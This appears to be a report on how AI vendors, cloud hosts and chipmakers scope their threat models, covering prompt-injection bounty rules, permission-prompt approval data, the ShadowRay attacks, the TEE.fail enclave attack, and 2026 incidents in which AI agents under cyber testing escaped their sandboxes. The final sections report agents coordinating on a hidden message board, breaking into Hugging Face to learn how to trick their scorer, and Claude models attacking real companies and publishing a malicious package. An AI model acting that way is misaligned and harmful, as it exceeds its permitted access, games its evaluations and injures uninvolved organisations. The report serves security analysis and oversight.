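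According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*, Koi reported the flaws on July 3, 2025, through Anthropic's program on HackerOne, a site where companies receive such reports. Anthropic accepted them as high severity, with a score of 8.9, and fixed them. Koi checked the fixes on September 19.

In both cases, someone else's words end up as code running on the victim's computer, and the victim would hardly notice the difference. But Anthropic had written the three faulty extensions itself, and a programmer could point to the lines that needed changing. In LayerX's attack, every extension did what its author intended, and the danger came from combining them. Anthropic therefore seems to have set its scope by whether the code was faulty rather than by whether the user was harmed.

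Bug programs normally require a report to identify a specific defect, since engineers can only patch a defect they can locate. This works less well for agents, because their most useful ability is combining tools in ways nobody planned. The company that makes the agent is best placed to limit those combinations.

### What the reward programs leave out

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies. The acceptance rate was 71% for prompt injection, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (confident false statements by a model). They also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most real incidents involved unsafe content, which vendors often exclude.

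The four largest programs differ mainly in how they treat prompt injection. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty alongside its existing security bounty. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the rules Google introduced in October 2025. The other two rows come from Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer chatbot, and the policy Anthropic posted in May 2026.

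| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks and harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In scope if it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Jailbreaks out of scope, though private programs pay for some |
| Google | Out of scope in itself, but attacks that alter a victim's account or leak data are in scope | Out of scope, with a reporting tool in each product |
| Microsoft | Out of scope if it affects only the attacker | Usually no reward, with a separate reporting category |
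| Anthropic | Not named | Out of scope, with a separate email address |

Google's rule is less strict than it sounds, because Google bases its bounties on what an attack does to a victim. It took much the same approach in Google (2023). OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives a qualifying example, an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. Under rules like these, an attack like LayerX's on a Google product would have a good chance of qualifying.

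OpenAI's 50% requirement helps its staff reproduce a report, but an attacker doesn't need to succeed that often. If an injected instruction works one time in ten and the attacker gets 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

Developers have good reasons to leave jailbreaks out of a public bounty. People can produce endless variations, and a single patch often can't fix one. Jailbreaking a chatbot to make it swear also harms nobody else. For the most dangerous kind, OpenAI (2026) has a private program that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, double the earlier reward.

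Microsoft and Anthropic also exclude some flaws because of what the user did. Microsoft usually doesn't pay for flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs those files, Anthropic's policy treats that as "the responsibility of the user", not as a vulnerability.

An older version of Microsoft's severity scale rated prompt injection that steals another user's data as critical if the victim did nothing, and as important, a lower rating, if the victim had to click. The lower rating makes sense only if people sometimes refuse to click. Microsoft currently pays up to $8,000 for critical flaws in this category and up to $4,000 for important ones.

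### No reward and no fix

A company may fix a security flaw even if it pays no reward for reporting it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five security problems in Antigravity, Google's coding agent. The blog's author had reported several of them in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google licensed for the product. Planted text could make the agent run an attacker's code, and the agent never asked the user before using connected tools. Google listed code execution and data theft through prompt injection as "known issues". The blogger Simon Willison explains that this made them ineligible for a reward, but that Google was working on fixes.

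Anthropic has a similar rule for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompts. It is working on a broad fix, so it will probably close new reports as duplicates. This does users little harm, because paying more researchers to find the same flaw doesn't get it fixed sooner. The rule would be more worrying if the fix never came, since outsiders would have lost their reason to keep looking.

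Anthropic may also do the reverse, paying $100 for a report that leads it only to describe a risk in its documentation, without changing the product. It refused to fix what LayerX reported on the ground that the user had consented, so that exclusion depends much more than the others on whether users can really supervise an agent.

### How well people supervise agents

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do look harder at some things.

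Many people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These figures cover programmers using Claude Code, and users of Claude Desktop may behave differently. Still, they suggest that many ordinary users fit Anthropic's description of LayerX's victim as someone who has let tools run without prompts.

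Anthropic also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The experiment tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly.

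Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each risky action in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so asking a person as well would have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%.

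Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment also tested only one way of asking, and people might do much better with five clear questions a day than with a hundred cryptic ones. Even so, only a very large bias could account for the gap between 13.6% and a figure that could support a threat model.

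Auto mode also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully.

The models themselves now seem to provide most of the protection against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each on its newest models. No attempts succeeded in auto mode, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted to the new ones might do better. But if the developer can prevent this many attacks by changing the model, it is hard to argue that users should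 be the ones to guard against planted instructions.

### The irony of asking a person to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention fades within about half an hour. They also lose skills they no longer practice, so they are poorly prepared to take over the hardest cases when the automation fails.

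A dangerous command is easy to miss in a permission prompt because it looks much like the safe ones the user has already seen. A programmer who lets an agent do most of the work may also become less familiar with the project, which makes it harder to judge what a command will do.

Auto mode relieves the user of most of this watching, but one of Bainbridge's ironies remains. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who has paid no attention for hours then has to take over just when the agent keeps attempting actions that look dangerous.

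Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, studied who is blamed when such arrangements fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish calls a person a *moral crumple zone* if they take the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people attributed to operator error. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open.

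A permission prompt shows a command but not necessarily its effects. If the command turns out to be an attack, the user is easy to blame, because they are the person closest to it and their approval is on record. Blaming the user is sometimes fair, for instance if a professional turns off every check on a company's main database to save time. It is much less fair if the user had to respond to hundreds of prompts that few people could assess.

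### Expert developers and ordinary consumers

Suppose an experienced software developer installs the extensions from LayerX's attack. Anthropic's exclusion does fairly well on the first of the five questions. Anthropic gave a reason that the developer can check, although it did so in reply to a bug report, where few users would see it. The developer knows what it means to let a tool run commands and can limit the damage. Willison recommends giving coding agents only passwords and keys for accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems. But if the developer works for a company, part of the risk falls on the company and its customers.

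Anthropic has tested the assumption that people catch dangerous commands, and it didn't hold. Adding an event to someone's calendar, as in LayerX's attack, also takes little skill, though the attack works only on people with the right extensions. Anthropic didn't say what would make it reconsider the exclusion, but its own data on approvals led it to reconsider the use of approval prompts. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, without mentioning LayerX's attack. The exclusion is defensible for a developer who isolates the agent, but only because the isolation would still work if the developer approved everything.

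Suppose the owner of the electronics shop installs the same extensions on the office computer to track deliveries. The owner is unlikely to have read Anthropic's reply to LayerX, and the one-click installation makes an extension look as harmless as a browser add-on. They wouldn't understand a request for approval to download a repository and run its build file. They could refuse everything they don't understand, but then the agent would be of little use.

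The security company Mindgard makes a similar point about Antigravity, which asks users to trust a project before they can use any of its main features. Because users have to agree to get those features, the developer can't infer much from their agreement about what they have accepted.

Anthropic's testers were professionals, so its results don't show how often consumers would catch a dangerous command, though consumers would probably do no better. The shop's customers, whose addresses are on the computer, have no say in what the shopkeeper approves. For consumers, the exclusion fails on every question except the comparison of attack paths, where it may hold because few shopkeepers install a tool that runs commands.

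Anthropic could treat the two groups differently without asking anyone more questions. Claude Desktop could, by default, block text in a calendar or email from directing a tool that runs commands. Developers who need that combination could choose once to turn it on, and the shopkeeper would never have to judge a command.

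## Cloud hosts, chips and serving software

A shopkeeper who approves a dangerous command has seen it, but neither the shop nor its customers see the several layers of hardware and software beneath the model. The people who build each layer usually trust the one below it.

### The layers under a model

Suppose the electronics shop stops renting a model from a developer and runs a free one on machines it rents from a cloud company. Its chatbot now depends on four layers:

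| Layer | Who usually looks after it | What people who build on it assume |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software, which loads the model and passes requests to it | The shop | Only the shop can give it work |
| Operating system | The shop or the cloud company | Programs can't read each other's data |
| Chip | The manufacturer designs it and the cloud company runs it | It does what its manual describes and nothing else |
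| Data center | The cloud company | Nobody opens the machines or attaches anything to them |

An attacker who controls one layer can usually access everything above it. For example, the shop can encrypt its order records on disk, but the chatbot has to work with them unencrypted, and whoever controls the operating system can read them then. A threat model that excludes a lower layer therefore tends to leave out more than one that excludes a higher layer.

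Cloud companies divide the work with their customers, which they call *shared responsibility*. The cloud company looks after the buildings, the machines and the software that splits each machine among customers. The customer looks after its own data, passwords and access settings. Who handles the layers in between depends on what the customer rents. If the shop rents a bare virtual machine (a share of a computer that behaves like a whole one), it has to update the operating system and secure everything it installs. If it rents a finished AI service, the cloud company does most of that, and the shop mainly decides who can use the service and what data goes into it.

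This split is sensible because Amazon can guard a building and the shop can't, while only the shop knows who should see its records. But it leaves customers responsible for network settings, which are easy to get wrong, and for any free software they install, whose maker may consider securing the network someone else's job. It also does little to protect customers from the cloud company itself.

### A program that runs whatever it receives

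Ray is free software that spreads AI work across a group of machines, known as a cluster. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users. Users send Ray jobs, which can contain any code, and Ray runs them. Until late 2025, Ray had no way to check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach its control panel over a network could run any code on the cluster.

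Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in 2023, including this one (CVE-2023-48022). In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale said it had fixed the other four but wrote that the lack of authentication was not "in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray exists to run other people's code, so in Anyscale's view the security boundary has to go around the cluster, and whoever runs the cluster must keep untrusted machines out. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but held back because it feared users would rely on it too much and neglect network security. It promised to add authentication in a future release.

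This argument is better than it sounds. A company that runs Ray behind a firewall, and checks the firewall, loses little from the missing authentication. People also become careless when they think something else is protecting them. However, Anyscale didn't apply the same reasoning to its own paid service. Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, on the company's blog, that the paid service already had this kind of authentication.

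Anyscale's position also made the flaw harder for others to find out about. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, marks the flaw as "disputed" and records the company's view that Ray is only for strictly controlled networks. According to the security company Oligo Security, many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws, and Google's database of flaws in open-source software didn't list this one. A security team could therefore get a clean scan and never learn that it was responsible for keeping outsiders from accessing Ray.

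### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters open to the internet, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters containing thousands of servers. The earliest sign of an attack dated from September 5, 2023, before the flaw the attackers used was public. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

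Most of the clusters Oligo identified were already running programs that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers or gave them remote control. The machines also held passwords for live databases and access codes for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power at risk were worth almost $1 billion, though the victims' losses were presumably much smaller.

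Anyscale still disputed that Ray had a flaw, but the OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classed the attacks as an AI incident because they had caused real harm.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), written for Oligo in November 2025, described a new campaign of attacks. The attackers sent out jobs that made any open Ray server report back to them, then used Ray's own scheduling feature to spread to every machine in the cluster. They used the compromised clusters to search for more. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another victim had left 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets exposed. After GitHub removed the attackers' account, they opened a new one within two hours.

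Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. But they also describe the growth as tenfold, which would mean a starting point of over 20,000. Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks. Still, even a small fraction of 230,000 is a lot of clusters exposed to the internet against the maker's instructions.

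### Why a written warning wasn't enough

Anyscale documented its assumption clearly, but Ray didn't enforce it or detect when it was false. Suppose 200,000 teams install Ray and 98% of them follow the instructions, which would be a very high rate for a warning. The other 4,000 clusters are still open, and an attacker can find them all by scanning the internet.

Ray's instructions weren't consistent, either. Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, encouraged users to make the control panel listen on every network connection. Depending on the firewall, that could open it to the whole internet. It is hard to hold users to an assumption that the examples they copy may break. Oligo also talked to industry experts who had never heard of the feature that accepts jobs.

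A private network didn't always protect Ray. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, describes another flaw that let a malicious web page reach Ray on a developer's laptop. Ray tried to block requests from web browsers by checking how they identified themselves, but Firefox and Safari let a web page change that. An attacker could therefore run commands on the laptop of a developer who visited a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement. A firewall didn't prevent this, because the requests came from the developer's own browser.

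Anyscale accepted this flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it in November 2025. In August 2026, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

### From a warning to a default

Anyscale added authentication in Ray 2.52, in November 2025, two years after promising it. When it is on, each machine and user in a cluster needs a shared token, which works like a password. The announcement described the feature as "opt-out", but Anyscale shipped it off by default.

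The security company VulnCheck reported that default as a new vulnerability. Within a week, the organization that had issued the catalog number withdrew it, partly because the report was not valid "based on the vendor's product security model", according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The report also overlapped with the older disputed entry. Anyscale's exclusion had thus become part of the official test for whether Ray had a flaw. A catalog needs a way to reject complaints about products that work as intended, but this test allows a maker to reduce its count of vulnerabilities by adding assumptions to its security model.

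The default began to change with Ray 2.59, released on October 2, 2026, according to pepy.tech's *ray*. According to Ray's documentation, this version turns authentication on for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. With another common way of starting a cluster, Ray uses a token if it finds one, and otherwise shows a warning and starts unprotected. Version 2.61 is to require tokens for every cluster unless someone turns the requirement off.

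If someone forgets to set up a token, older versions of Ray still run the cluster, and anyone who can reach it can use it. Under the rules for 2.61, a cluster without a token won't start, and according to Ray's documentation, the error message tells the user how to create one. Tokens don't replace a firewall, since they never expire and can cross a network unencrypted, but they remain in place when the firewall is missing.

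Another vendor can also enforce the assumption. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI software, includes a "controlled network environment" for Ray that isolates clusters by default. Anyscale's original exclusion is much easier to defend when a Red Hat customer runs Ray than when a student runs the same software with a setup copied from the internet.

### Keeping data secret from the host

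*Confidential computing* is meant to keep a cloud company out of the machines it rents to customers. A firewall can keep out strangers, but not the machine's owner. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that confidential computing separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

The chip sets aside a protected area, called a secure enclave or a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts whatever the protected program stores in memory, so someone who controls the operating system sees only scrambled data. It can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of what code it is running. The customer checks the signature before sending any secrets.

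This idea is attractive for AI because a patient could ask a model about their symptoms without the host reading the question, and a developer could run its model on another company's machines without that company copying the weights. If the protection worked against everyone, it would largely settle the argument over whether cloud staff count as insiders, because they would have nothing useful to steal.

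### The TEE.fail research

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company announced an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

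The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same. An observer who can't read the data can still see when it repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. Intel's earlier version for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version can protect a terabyte. The weaker encryption made room for large AI models, which wouldn't fit in 512 megabytes.

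The attack affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which together make up nearly all the server products of this kind on sale. On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key for signing attestations, which let them make an unprotected computer look like a genuine secure enclave. They also got past the checks for NVIDIA's version, which protects data on the graphics chips that run most AI models. To do so, they forged the Intel attestation and passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. One of the programs they ran unprotected this way was a front end for a language model.

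The attack requires both physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Most burglars would not have both, but the machine's operator does. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

### What the chipmakers and their customers promise

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Neither company had much choice about existing chips. Intel told the researchers it could not change the memory encryption through an update, so a real fix would need new hardware.

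NVIDIA's position is harder to determine. Its introduction to confidential computing on the H100 chip names physical attacks among the risks to customers' data, then presents the technology as a way to process data securely. The table of contents of NVIDIA's white paper on the chip lists a section on out-of-scope threats, but a customer who reads only the introduction could easily expect protection from physical attacks. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a research paper, had to piece together how the system works from "fragmented and incomplete information" and resort to informed speculation about some components.

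The companies that build services on these chips often promise more than the chipmakers do. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica reporter counted more than a dozen organizations, besides those already discussed, whose assurances were "confusing, misleading, or false". Meta, for example, uses AMD's technology for AI features in WhatsApp and tells users that not even Meta can read what they send to those features. It told Ars Technica that its extra protections would stop attackers from impersonating its servers, but it didn't dispute that the TEE.fail attack could still extract secrets.

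AMD guarantees, roughly, that the host can't read the data as long as nobody physically attacks the hardware. Meta's service promises its users that not even the host can read their data, but leaves out that condition, and users have no way of knowing about it. Because Meta controls the hardware, users are in practice trusting Meta not to tamper with it. That trust may be quite reasonable, but the technology was supposed to make it unnecessary.

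The chipmakers add to the confusion. According to Ars Technica, all three promote enclaves for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a top threat. One security veteran was surprised that Intel and AMD would declare physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

### Who runs the building

Chipmakers have a good argument for excluding physical attacks from their threat models. Intel can't control who enters somebody else's data center. The company that runs the data center can install cameras, vet its technicians and restrict access to the machines, and it can do this for thousands of servers at once. Building the same protection into every chip would make all customers pay for it, including those whose machines are already physically secure.

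This defense works when the customer trusts the operator. Suppose the shop rents machines from a large cloud company and worries about criminals who break into the operating system remotely. Confidential computing adds a real obstacle for them. To use TEE.fail, they would also have to get someone with a recording device into a guarded building, and nobody would do that for the shop's order records.

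The chipmakers' exclusion makes the operator responsible for physical security, which fails when the operator is the adversary. Some cryptocurrency networks let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it produces a valid attestation. One of them, Secret, was worth $57 million, and all the computers that validate its transactions share a single master key. Chuang and colleagues showed that one dishonest operator could obtain that key and read everything the network was meant to keep secret. If 100 independent operators each have a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

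A large cloud company that competes with its customer is somewhere in between. Its physical security will keep out intruders, but it won't protect the customer from the company itself. If an AI developer fears that the company's executives would back a theft of its weights, confidential computing offers much less protection than the name suggests, because such an attacker can easily afford $1,000. It still offers some protection, because the theft would require people to tamper with hardware deliberately, and one of them might reveal it.

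Forged attestations also affect customers whose own host is honest. Someone who extracts a key from a machine at home can use it to impersonate a machine in a secure data center, so customers can no longer tell from a valid signature alone where their data is going. According to *TEE.fail*, some networks are starting to verify that a machine is in a known cloud facility, or to accept only specific processors in places known to be secure. Both measures let customers check the chipmakers' assumption that the building is secure, but they also require customers to trust the operator again, which many of these networks were designed to avoid.

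### Ray and the chipmakers on the five questions

Anyscale, Intel and AMD all publicly stated their exclusions and gave or cited a reason, which many AI developers do not do. The statements were less useful downstream, because scanners hid Ray's disputed flaw and AI services left out the chipmakers' condition.

Both exclusions assign the risk to whoever runs the cluster or the building. A cloud company knows it has to guard its data centers and is good at it. Many Ray users didn't know they had to secure their clusters, though a competent administrator could have done it in an afternoon. The operator doesn't bear all the harm in either case. The 2025 attackers used Ray clusters to attack other people's websites, whose owners may never have heard of Ray.

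The two differ least in testing. For years, Ray didn't check whether it was open to the internet, and an ordinary attestation doesn't show whether someone has attached a device to the memory. In both cases, outsiders did the testing. Anyscale has since published a tool that checks for open connections, but users have to know about the danger to look for it.

The excluded path into Ray was very easy to exploit because it took only one request to an open server. This is the main reason Anyscale's exclusion was bad for the general public, however sound it was for experts. The path around a secure enclave is hard for an outsider but cheap for an operator. The chipmakers' exclusion is therefore sound for customers who would trust the operator anyway, but not for those who bought the technology to avoid having to.

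Anyscale eventually reconsidered, but it added authentication only after two years and two waves of attacks, and left it off by default. Chipmakers have also had a fairly clear reason to reconsider. Some networks had dismissed physical attacks because they needed a laboratory and expensive equipment, but the price has since fallen by a factor of about 170. Intel responded that its scope had not changed. That is an honest description of what it can do for chips it has already sold, but it would be a poor reason to build the next generation the same way.

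## Test environments and outside evaluators

Intel and AMD rely on somebody else to guard the building. Similarly, AI developers rely on a sealed test environment when they measure how well a new model can hack, because they switch off the model's usual safeguards for these tests. In 2026, models under test attacked real companies from environments that OpenAI and Anthropic had believed were sealed.

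### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Publicly released models have filters that block help with serious cyberattacks. If testers leave the filters on, a low score could mean either that the model can't hack or that the filters worked. The developer needs to know which, because some people will get past the filters. OpenAI also uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

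In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, on another computer and tells the model to break in and fetch it. This is harmless only because the model cannot reach any real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

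In the equation for scoped claims, let A be the assumption that the test is contained. If A holds, the chance of harm to outsiders is close to zero, so nearly all the risk comes from P(harm | not A) × P(not A). Switching off the safeguards increases P(harm | not A). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate at which a model attacked the computers around its test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. A test without those protections therefore needs much better containment than an ordinary product does.

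Rare failures also add up because testers run these exercises so often. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular tests models for several leading developers, typically running thousands of simulations over two or three days. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a round of 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident, and ten such rounds together would have a 99% chance.

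### How OpenAI sealed its tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated computer in the cloud with no direct access to the internet. Agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service made by another company. OpenAI hosted the service, which fetched packages from the internet for them.

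This design assumed that the agents would stay inside their containers and work separately, and that the package service would only deliver packages. OpenAI says the controls addressed uncontrolled outgoing traffic, visits to forbidden destinations and the difficulty of tracing what a model had done. Those risks all concern where an agent's traffic goes. They don't include agents attacking the service that carries the traffic or sharing what they learn with each other.

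The models got past the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

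| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note in the package service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An agent gets onto the internet, and an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and going online |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashes the package service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
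| July 8 | With the service rebuilt and tests running again, agents get back online and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI system |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

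By late May, somebody at OpenAI knew that the agents weren't isolated from each other or from the internet. But OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July crash didn't know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. They blocked the routes they had found, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI was already using AI to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run these monitors on the ExploitGym tests. It estimates that the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. The June alert reached people, but they let the test continue, so another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless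 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Who paid for the break-in

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. According to Axios, they also obtained passwords and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

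Hugging Face had to clean up after the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement, all before it knew who was responsible. It also passed some of the work to its users by advising them to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It had to use an open-weight model on its own machines instead. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the models that carried out the attack. It later gave Hugging Face access to its program for trusted defenders.

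OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets too, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, but OpenAI, unlike the outside services, had the power to stop the test.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Two representatives in Congress introduced a bill that cited the incident as an example of AI evading human control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require developers to report such events only if they happened outside structured testing, so it might not have covered this one.

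### What the agents wanted, and what the investigators could examine

OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but treated rejection by the scorer as a risk. According to Forlini, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

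OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check that worried the agents, so none of this improved their scores.

OpenAI considers the incident a failure of both alignment and safeguards. It found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, that the agents rarely gave up, and that they adopted goals from one another. The test itself made these problems worse. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. A sandbox that contains an agent working on a solvable problem may fail to contain it once it has run out of legitimate things to try.

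The outside investigation also had exclusions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, which covers the agents' behavior during the attack but not the weeks when OpenAI's staff could have prevented it. OpenAI is reviewing those weeks itself. A wider investigation would be more reassuring, particularly since *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier, similar episode, which it confirmed only after Reuters wrote about it.

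### A sealed test that was never sealed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents across six runs, all involving test environments built by Irregular.

Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew.

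- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords from it to get further into that company's systems.
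- An internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application.

Anthropic tried to notify the three organizations on July 27. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. The count of three also leaves out any other owners of the 15 systems that ran the package.

The problem fell in a gap between the two companies' scopes. Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access, but only Irregular, which controlled the network, could make that true. Someone needed to verify the assumption, and nobody did. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more closely. Trying to load a web page from the test machine would probably have been enough.

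Irregular's account helps explain how such a basic check gets missed. Some of its tests need internet access because real attackers use it, and setups vary by customer. Irregular now plans to write down each test's assumptions and agree on them with the customer. It also says real intrusions are hard to spot in the logs of a hacking test because nearly everything in them looks like an attack.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes one critic, Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec, as saying that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Irregular also said it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached. Its customers are AI developers, so this statement doesn't cover the companies that the models attacked.

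Several developers relied on the same unchecked assumption. OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real system during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) explained that the fictional target in its case again shared a name with a real website. Irregular has not published the total number of incidents.

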